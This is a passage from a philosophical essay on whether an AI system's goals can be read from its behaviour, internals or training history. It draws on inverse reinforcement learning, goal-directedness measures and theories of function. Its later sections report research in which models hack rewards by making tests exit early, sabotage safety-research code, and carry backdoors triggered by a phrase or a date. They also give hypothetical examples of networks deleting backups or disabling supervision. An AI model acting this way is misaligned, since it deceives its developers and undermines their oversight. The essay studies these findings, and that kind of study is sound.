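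In the usual setting, the system is in one of several states, chooses an action, and moves to another state with a probability that depends on its current state and the action. A reward that comes t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the greatest discounted total on average.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. If R lists the reward for each state, the policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

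(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here Pa contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, Pπ contains the probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γPπ)⁻¹R gives the total reward the system can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The inequality therefore means the system could never do better by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

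Many reward functions usually pass this test, and any constant one always does. If R gives every state the same reward, such as zero, the left-hand side is zero and every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward function, because an agent that cares about nothing may do anything, including what an agent with a goal would do.

A constant reward is compatible with the policy but fairly easy to dismiss, because it gives no reason to expect that policy. An indifferent agent choosing at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a particular series of ten two-way choices. Reward functions that predict the behaviour as well as the intended one are more serious rivals.

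### Differences that never affect behaviour

Some of these rival reward functions differ only in how they are written. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does adding the same amount to the reward in every state when the process never ends. Amin and Singh compare choosing between such functions to choosing between dollars and cents. They treat the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same incentives in different units.

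A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a delivery robot goes from a hall through a corridor to the post room, where its run ends. It earns 10, only for arriving, and γ is 0.9. If the corridor is then given a potential of 5 and the other two places a potential of 0, the robot earns 4.5 for entering the corridor, 5 for going on to the post room and −5 for going back to the hall. The direct route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the new ones. The robot gains nothing by pacing in and out of the corridor, because each round trip is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If it instead earned a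 bonus of 4.5 for entering the corridor with no penalty for leaving, pacing forever would be worth more than delivering the post.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies in any environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive scaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve them without further assumptions about the environment.

A robot with the shaped rewards would never give up anything for progress that it would not give up for arrival. A dispositionalist therefore has good reason to count the two as one goal, and to say that the shaped rewards do not give the robot a different goal. A representationalist might disagree if the robot's network contained a separate record of progress.

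### Differences that appear in a new environment

Other reward functions produce the same behaviour only as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot can stay where it is for a reward of 4, or take a lift that is equally likely to go to the post room or the canteen. One robot gets 10 for reaching the post room and nothing for the canteen, and another gets the reverse. Taking the lift is worth 5 on average to both, so both take it. If an engineer then repairs the lift so that it always goes to the post room, the first robot will still take it but the second will stay where it is.

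Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how much ambiguity of each kind different policies leave. An optimal policy reveals which actions are best but not by how much. A policy that makes mistakes can reveal more if mistakes that lose more reward are rarer and the researcher knows exactly how their frequency depends on the loss. The only remaining ambiguity then comes from potential-based shaping and from changes that keep the average reward for each action the same, like the swap of rewards in the lift example.

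That remaining ambiguity can be very large in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the results of an action change, data from the old environment may put no limit on how much the action is worth in the new one. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the state the system ends up in, as it does in the lift example.

Amin and Singh's remedy is to watch the agent in several environments. If the researcher can choose any environments with the same states and actions, a few are enough to recover a reward function that depends only on the state, apart from its scale and zero point. This result does not hold for an agent whose reward is the same in every state.

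For an AI system, "the whole policy" could therefore mean what the system does in one environment, or what it would do in others as well. A table of what a robot does in one building covers only the first. The full dispositional profile covers both, so ambiguity like that in the lift example comes from missing data and doesn't threaten dispositionalism. However, Amin and Singh assume that the agent responds optimally to each new environment. A network with fixed weights can respond to the repaired lift only if its input shows that the lift has changed. If developers retrain it instead, they are studying the dispositions of a new system.

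### Three planners with the same policy

All of this assumes that the system is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption. The paper is about how an AI system could learn what people want, but the same problem arises when people try to learn what an AI system wants.

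They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows only the result, p(R) = π, and has to work out both parts. Suppose a heating controller always heats a cold room and cools a hot one. At least three combinations of planner and reward would make it heat a cold room:

| Planner | Reward for heating | Reward for cooling | Action |
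|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Heat |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Heat |
| Heats cold rooms and cools hot ones, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Heat |

On the first line, the controller has the goal of heating the room and succeeds. On the second, it has the goal of not heating the room and always fails. On the third, it has no preference but behaves the same way. An observer could write similar lines for a hot room, or for any other policy, by awarding a point for whatever the system would do.

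More observation will not distinguish the three combinations, because they all predict the same action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. For example, an observer could say that the controller wants to win at chess and has a planner that always responds to that desire by adjusting the temperature.

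### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

A natural response is that these alternatives are contrived, and that observers should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

No planner–reward pair can be much simpler than the policy it explains, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. A short instruction can also turn a program for the policy into a strange pair. For the planner that ignores rewards, the instruction is to output this policy whatever the reward function. The strange pairs are therefore always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish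 a sensible pair from its opposite either.

The sensible explanation of human behaviour is probably more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The sensible explanation has to contain such details, while the planner that ignores rewards only has to reproduce the behaviour. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that the extra information is not in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

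The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would build the answer into the language, and that their result holds for any language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

The conjecture is weaker for a system that makes few mistakes. The shortest program for a strong chess player's policy might well be a search for checkmate, and the sensible explanation would then be about as simple as any other, though still no simpler than its opposite. But the planner that "ignores rewards" would then contain a search for checkmate, and denying that it had that goal would seem to depend on where we drew the line between planner and reward.

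Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People routinely agree about what other people want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity plays the same role for interpretationists. The assumptions may be reasonable, but observers could not have learned them from the behaviour they are interpreting.

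### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

A more modest project is to measure how well a suggested goal predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, based a measure of this kind on Dennett's intentional stance. They construct a series of model agents that pursue the suggested goal with different degrees of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. They then find the model that best predicts the real system and compare its predictions with random guessing:

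score = largest average of [log(probability the model gives the action) − log(1 / number of possible actions)].

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives this a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

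A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model that reliably does the worst thing predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that they could give such a mouse a negative score. That would be sensible, but it would add the assumption that a system which reliably avoids something does not want it, which is the assumption needed to rule out the perfectly incompetent heating controller.

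One of their experiments shows how easily behaviour can suggest the wrong goal. A simulated agent had to cross a grid of 40 squares to reach a goal region between one and four squares long. They calculated the best policy for reaching each region, then scored how well the goal explained it. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies would have reached the region by luck. But when their algorithm could search for a goal that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The best policies headed for the nearest squares in the region, so the goal of reaching only those squares explained the behaviour better than the true goal did.

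The score also depends on which outcomes researchers choose to consider. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the suggested goal is simply to take the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. If researchers leave out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. And since the score averages over the situations the system gets into, two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that methods which examine a network's mechanisms might avoid some of these problems, though they thought such methods were less practical at the time.

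### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard think there are deeper problems. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may be indistinguishable from one that is wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse a score of zero, since a system cannot score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every possible behaviour would get the same score, so a zero does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They make a similar point about a mouse that "collects" a black hole, which will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns.

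These examples are convincing objections to judging goals from one environment. They are less of a problem for someone who knows the full profile, which includes what the mouse would do if someone put cheese in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures what a system can do and then how fully it uses those abilities on a task. This helps to distinguish a system that can't reach a goal from one that isn't pursuing it.

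Their objection about granularity is more difficult. It concerns how to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition. Testers can settle some cases by changing the mouse's cheese or its grid. But if two conditions always occur together in the situations the mouse could be in, none of its choices will distinguish them.

Multiple agents create further problems. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and one might walk away from the cheese as a bluff. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the calculations quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

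Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since the result depends on the model. They suggest observing agents in realistic simulations instead, without assuming that the agents have internal goals. That is a sensible way to find out what agents will do, but it produces more evidence about behaviour, which does not help settle whether the agents have such goals.

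Their conclusion also seems stronger than their argument. A car's speed depends on what someone measures it against, but its speed relative to the road is still an objective fact. Similarly, once researchers have fixed the possible actions, outcomes and situations, how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour does not depend on anyone's opinion. The argument does show that there may be no single correct choice of outcomes, and so no single answer to how goal-directed a system is.

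### Recovering a world model but not a goal

Behaviour does fix some things that people might have expected to find only by looking inside a system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment. Their agent takes a goal as an instruction, for example to reach one place and then another. They assume that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal with up to n steps. An observer can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

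√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and at most about 0.007 when n is 10,001.

The method is to give the agent a choice of two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, an observer might tell it to make a machine jam either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. A competent agent will tend to pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. The observer can estimate how often the machine jams by changing the number 30 and noting where the agent switches goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method worked well even with agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment.

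Richens and colleagues also found an exception, which is that an agent that pursues only immediate results can perform perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem shows that an agent contains a world model only in the sense that the information is in its policy. It does not show that the agent uses that information to plan. A large enough lookup table with the right responses would contain a world model in the same sense.

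The theorem does not do the same for goals because the observer supplies them. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning finds a policy from a goal and an environment, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and an environment, and their own method finds the environment from a policy and a goal. A tester who suspects that a model has a hidden goal does not know the goal, which the theorem takes as given.

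The assumption of competence also matters, because it excludes an agent that tries to fail at whatever anyone asks. Observers can check competence at following instructions by counting successes, since the instructions are public. If nobody has identified a system's goal, however, observers do not know what would count as success, so they cannot check its competence at pursuing that goal in the same way.

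### Indeterminate goals, or something besides behaviour

If two descriptions of a system's goal fit everything it would ever do, then either there is no fact about which is right, or something besides behaviour makes one of them right.

A dispositionalist can sometimes avoid this choice by appealing to the definition of a goal. On Stalnaker's definition, the heating controller cannot want to keep a cold room cold, because it is not disposed to act in ways that would keep it cold if its beliefs were true. That rules out the perfectly incompetent planner, unless the observer also says that the controller has its beliefs backwards. Saying so brings back the problem of assigning beliefs and desires together. The definition also counts the planner that ignores rewards as wanting a comfortable room. So the three planners do not refute premise 1, because a dispositionalist already has a rule for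 choosing between them, although the rule comes from a theory of goals and not from the controller's behaviour.

Where the definition gives no answer, the dispositionalist can accept that the goal is indeterminate. This seems harmless when the competing goals would never lead to different actions. For example, there may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheese or something that always accompanies cheese.

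Indeterminacy matters more when someone else acts on the goal. Suppose an assistant is trying to give a person what she wants, and her behaviour fits both a reward function and its opposite. The assistant's best action depends on which one is hers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, if any reward function is possible, whatever the assistant does could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make. Anyone who wanted to satisfy an AI system's desires for its own sake would be in the assistant's position.

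The other possibility is that something besides behaviour fixes the goal, though it need not be inside the system. It could be a convention among interpreters, in which case someone who already knew the system's behaviour would learn nothing more about its goal by examining the network. It could also be the system's surroundings or history. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that is searching for cheese but registers only that it is looking for something yellow. If they are right that cheese is its goal, a perfect description of its brain might not show this.

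### Could the algorithm tell the planners apart?

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which reading an algorithm seems to reveal a goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand, based on his confidence.

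If Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%, she seems to want Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this inference holds only if the parts of the algorithm mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might record something else.

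The two algorithms would act differently in other hands, for example if Bob played timidly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people could in practice find out what Alice wants by watching her in other circumstances. So the example shows that knowing her algorithm can tell us more about what she wants than a single action does, but not that it can tell us more than her complete policy would. The three heating controllers are a better test because they act alike in every situation.

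An engineer could easily tell the three programs apart by reading their code. One chooses the action with the highest number, one chooses the action with the lowest, and one has no numbers to compare. But the first two may not differ in their goals. Programmers often write software that minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. If the number attached to each action is a cost, the program that chooses the lowest number is a competent heating controller, and it looked perverse only because the number was labelled "reward".

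The label could be right if other parts of the program used the number as a reward. Suppose the controller also had a learning component, currently switched off, that would strengthen whatever had led to high numbers. A functionalist would have some reason to say that the controller aims at high numbers and that a faulty component makes it choose low ones. Repairing the fault would make the controller start cooling cold rooms. A dispositionalist could use this discovery to predict how the repaired controller would behave, but would say that the present one wants to keep the room comfortable.

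On a functionalist theory like Lewis's, the program with no numbers to compare has no goal, and neither does the delivery robot that runs on a lookup table. A representationalist would also ask whether anything in the other two programs represents a comfortable room, or whether they only contain a score for each action. For a dispositionalist or a pure interpretationist, all three controllers have the same goal, and their code matters only for explaining how they pursue it and what they would do if someone changed them.

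Someone who found the minus sign in the faulty controller might still not know whether it was a mistake or a convention, but they could ask the programmer what it was for. Nobody writes the weights of a trained network, so the nearest equivalent is to find out what its training rewarded.

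## Training as evidence about goals and as part of what a goal is

Knowing what a network's training rewarded may help someone predict what the network will do. It may also help them work out what the network's internal states are for, if a state's purpose depends on the history that produced it.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates these two roles when he discusses the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Nagel had rejected the view that a biological process has a goal because an inherited program guides it. One of his reasons was that people can judge whether a process has a goal without seeing a program. Okasha replies that how people can tell whether something has a goal is a separate question from what makes it have one.

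The screening-off test makes the difference more exact. As before, G is the hypothesis that a system has a certain goal, b is its behaviour in tests, F is its full dispositional profile and I is its internals. Let H be its training history. If history is useful only for prediction, it changes the probability of each profile after the tests, P(F | b, H), but someone who already knew the whole profile would learn nothing more about the goal from the history. If history is part of what a goal is, P(G | F, I, H) can differ from P(G | F, I), so two networks could have the same profile and weights but different goals.

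### Functions that come from selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce and thumping didn't, so only pumping explains why animals have hearts today. According to the selected-effects theory of function, this history makes pumping the heart's function. A part can therefore keep its function when it can no longer perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin although it can't secrete any. If functions were just present dispositions, the gland would have lost its function along with its ability.

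Something can persist because of an effect it has without that effect being its function. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip lasts because it lets the current through him, but nobody would say that the grip's function is to conduct electricity. Most defenders of the theory therefore require a process of selection.

Ruth Millikan applied the theory to the mind in 1984. On her account, a representation's meaning depends on the systems that use it and on what had to be true for those systems to do their job in the past. Suppose a signal in a frog's brain makes the frog snap at something. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them, so the signal means that food is there, even when the frog snaps at a lead pellet.

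Millikan and David Papineau treated a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a case that this view handles better than a simple dispositional theory does. A nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and this belief makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Millikan can explain why, because causing double faults is not the function of his belief.

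For a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection, since it strengthens weights that lead to good results and changes those that don't. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language model training is selective enough to satisfy theories of this kind.

But a function is not always a goal. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down over the day. Experiments with artificial light show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Natural selection probably favoured the movement because of something that varies with the light, such as the danger from predators. Someone who inferred the plankton's goal from their evolutionary history could therefore mistake the movement's function for its goal.

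### Learning as the source of a goal

Fred Dretske thought that action has to be explained by an individual's history of learning, not by evolution. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in response to that state because the pellets taste good. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets, since pecking in response to an unrelated state would not have been rewarding. Dretske would say that the state then has the function of indicating red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state means.

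Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could set up the same one. Butlin answers that without this requirement a thermostat would be an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this is not a full justification.

Timothy Schroeder, who studied under Dretske, argued that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. When a football supporter sees her team score, for example, her representation of the team's success contributes to a signal that strengthens whatever habits of thought and action were just active. Schroeder identified the source of this signal as the brain's dopamine system, which he thought was the common cause of the actions, pleasures and thoughts that people associate with wanting something. He concluded that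 desire is this learning mechanism, in the way that water is H₂O, and that the actions, pleasures and thoughts are its usual effects.

It follows that a creature could want a sunny day without being disposed to do anything about it or to feel pleased when the sun came out, provided it could represent sunshine and learn in the right way. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, on Schroeder's account, a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means of keeping quantities such as blood sugar near their proper levels. The review also notes that dopamine cells respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that about 14% of those in the midbrain respond to unpleasant events, so the dopamine signal reflects more than what somebody wants.

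Schroeder's theory is less historical than it looks, because it concerns what a representation can do to learning now, not how the representation got there. A network deployed with fixed weights no longer learns by reward, so the theory oddly seems to imply that it has no desires, even if it keeps trying to lock out its administrators. The theory is also difficult to apply during training, because a separate program often calculates the reward, and it isn't obvious that any representation inside the network is driving the learning.

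### Butlin on systems trained by reward

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training gave it a pattern of activations that correlates with pictures of pandas, and connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

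Butlin argues that the difference is in how AlexNet learned. Its training was supervised, so the training program supplied the correct answer for each picture. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system's actions affect the situations it meets later, and nobody tells it which action was correct, so it has to find out which actions eventually lead to reward.

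One common method, Q-learning, does this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, γ is the discount for delay, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. Take the delivery robot that earns 10 for reaching the post room from a corridor, with γ at 0.9, all its estimates starting at zero, and each correction moving an estimate half of the way. On the first run, the estimate for going forward from the corridor rises from 0 to 5, while the estimate for entering the corridor from the hall stays at 0. On the second run, entering the corridor still earns nothing, but it leads to a place where the estimate is now 5, so the correction is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the estimate rises to 2.25. The robot comes to favour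 entering the corridor because of where it leads.

Butlin says that a system is an agent, and has goals, only if its behaviour results from a learning process that is sensitive in this way to the consequences of its outputs. The system need not still be learning, so a network with frozen weights remains an agent if such a process explains what it does. A program that learns which of several fruit machines pays best generally does not qualify, because its choices never change the situation it faces. A program that plans a route using a map its programmer supplied does not qualify either, because it has learned nothing.

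Butlin also considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement-learning agent does. The copy has the same policy as the original, but he denies that it is an agent. The usefulness of each action shaped the training data, but the copy itself only learned to match outputs to inputs. Butlin thus directly denies premise 1, the claim that to have a goal is to have certain behavioural dispositions.

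In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because nothing they produced in training affected their next input. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train many language models on long tasks, such as repairing a program and running it again, and this training seems to meet his conditions. Training on single replies is harder to classify. If each word counts as an output, it becomes part of the next input and can help or hinder what follows. But if the whole reply counts as the output, the model is more like the fruit-machine program.

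### The same weights by chance

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact replica of him from other molecules. Philosophers call the replica Swampman. It walks and talks as Davidson would, and most people would say that it has thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists the theories of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Karen Neander among those this intuition challenges, because on those theories a creature with no history has no states with functions, and therefore no states with meanings.

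The AI counterpart of Swampman is a computer that fills a file with random bits that happen to match a trained network's weights exactly. For a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of this is about 1 in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion. But the comparison is more exact than in Swampman's case, because the two networks have identical internals and identical dispositions to behave. If the trained one has a goal and the random one doesn't, the difference can only be due to their histories.

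The obvious objection is that the two networks are equally dangerous. If the trained network would delete a company's backups when nobody was looking, so would the other, and the company would have the same reason to keep both away from its servers. A concept of a goal that applied to only one of them would be of little help in deciding which networks to run.

Butlin accepts that a Swampman would not immediately be an agent. He could reply to the objection that he is explaining one of several senses of "goal", the one he says distinguishes the standards that apply to agents from those that apply to hearts and other parts. He doesn't claim to describe what a person has in mind when acting. Someone worried about the backups could apply a dispositional word to both networks, such as goal*, which is modelled on Schwitzgebel's belief*.

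The example is unrealistic, because anyone who finds a capable network can be practically certain that somebody trained it. But Butlin's copy raises the same problem in a realistic form, since companies often train one model to imitate another. If the imitation were perfect, the historical theory would imply that the original has a goal and the copy does not, but this distinction would not help an engineer decide which of them to disconnect.

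*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) keeps the idea that functions fix meanings but takes the functions from people's purposes instead of from training. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does to help the whole system answer them, even if nobody knows about the component. Roman concrete, for example, lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but forming them is still the minerals' function because it helps the concrete last, as the Romans wanted.

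Unlike a purely causal account, the proposal allows for components to malfunction and representations to be mistaken. It also suits researchers who examine networks better than the historical account does, because they usually want to know how a component affects the tasks people now use the model for. And it treats the trained network and the random one alike if people use them for the same thing.

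The proposal is less helpful with the goals that worry people most, such as a hidden goal of disabling supervision. It explains what internal states represent by what they contribute to the model's intended function, and nobody deploys a model for that purpose. A component that served only this goal would contribute nothing to the intended function, so it seems the proposal could not explain what the component represents. The proposal could call the component a fault, but the company would still want to know what goal it served.

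Functions might instead come from how a system maintains itself now. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama say that a heart is for pumping because its pumping sustains the rest of the body, which in turn sustains the heart. They extend this to behaviour, where habits support one another and a goal organises some of them. On this view, Swampman would have goals from his first moment, but neither of the two networks clearly would, since a file of weights does nothing to maintain itself.

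So if a historical theory is right, training-based evidence can bear on a goal without predicting any behaviour, and step 3 of the argument is false. But the extra fact about the goal makes no difference to anything the system will ever do.

### One reward, several goals

The predictive role of training raises none of these difficulties, and researchers can test it. In a well-known early example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a computer game in which a character jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the goal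 its developers intended did not.

Anyone who watched the agent in training would have seen it collect coin after coin. Someone who read the program that generated the levels would also have known that the coin was always at the end of the level, just as the cheese was always in the same corner. This training record couldn't show whether the agent was after the coin or the end of the level, but it suggested testing the agent with the coin moved elsewhere. It also suggested varying the coin's position during training. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

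Historical theories don't give a clear answer about what this agent was aiming at. Dretske noticed the same difficulty with bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them down towards the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up to their deaths. They may have made a mistake about where the oxygen is, or the magnets may have done what they are for, which is to follow the magnetic field. Similarly, training strengthened the agent's tendency to run right because running right led to coins. One could say that the running is for getting coins and that an agent that runs past a coin is malfunctioning.

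Neander's theory of perception suggests the other answer. She argues that selection can favour a sensitivity only if the system has it, and a frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving things but not to their food value. If the CoinRun agent never responded to the coin itself, training can't have selected it for doing so. This answer fits the agent's behaviour better, but we can reach it only by knowing what the agent responds to, which is a fact about its dispositions.

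### Narrow training with broad effects

Anyone who has read CoinRun's level generator can easily list the rival goals, but language models can generalise in ways that are much harder to guess. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI systems should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, but the version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

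The most important comparison here used the same flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become hostile. Someone who looked only at the code the two models learned to write would have found no difference between them, but the requests in their training records differed.

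Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The model then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it wasn't. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe, while anyone who read the training data would have seen the phrase repeatedly.

A later paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), describes a model whose training examples all showed good behaviour and matched the aims of the protective robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous aims of that film's robot. Someone predicting this from the training record would need to recognise the character and know that the model had read about both films.

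Hostile answers are weak evidence of a goal, since a model may talk about enslaving people without being disposed to act on it. Stronger evidence comes from a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit early so that the tests are recorded as passed. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, in which the tricks worked.

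As the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other misconduct rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to do those things. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

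The researchers repeated the training, changing only the instructions, which now told the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat on almost every task, but the other misconduct was 75–90% lower. They suggest that text from a model's early training links cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat against its developers' wishes also learns the rest, and that permission breaks this link. The model may also have learned to connect its bad behaviour with the instruction, and so shown less of it when the instruction was absent. That would be less reassuring, because some other prompt might bring the behaviour back.

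On either explanation, the result counts against any simple theory on which a system aims at whatever its training rewarded, because both models were rewarded for the same cheating but ended up with different dispositions. A historical theory could include the instructions and the early reading in the relevant history, but it would then need a principle for deciding which parts of a model's past determine its goal and which only influence it.

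Even the full text of the training examples can be too little evidence of what a model will learn from them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not start from the same weights. Nobody could have found the preference for owls by reading the numbers, but a record of where the numbers came from would have given a reason to check for it.

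All these predictions depend on knowing how training tends to generalise, which researchers have learned mainly by testing trained models. Betley and colleagues did not expect their first result, and before it appeared, someone reading the 6,000 training examples would probably have predicted a model that wrote bad code. Because of that result, anyone reading the same examples now has reason to test for much more than bad code.

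Systems with nearly identical training records can also behave differently by chance. In an experiment published in 2020, Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same data and varying only the random elements of the final stage of training. On ordinary test questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

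## How an internal measurement comes to count as evidence of a goal

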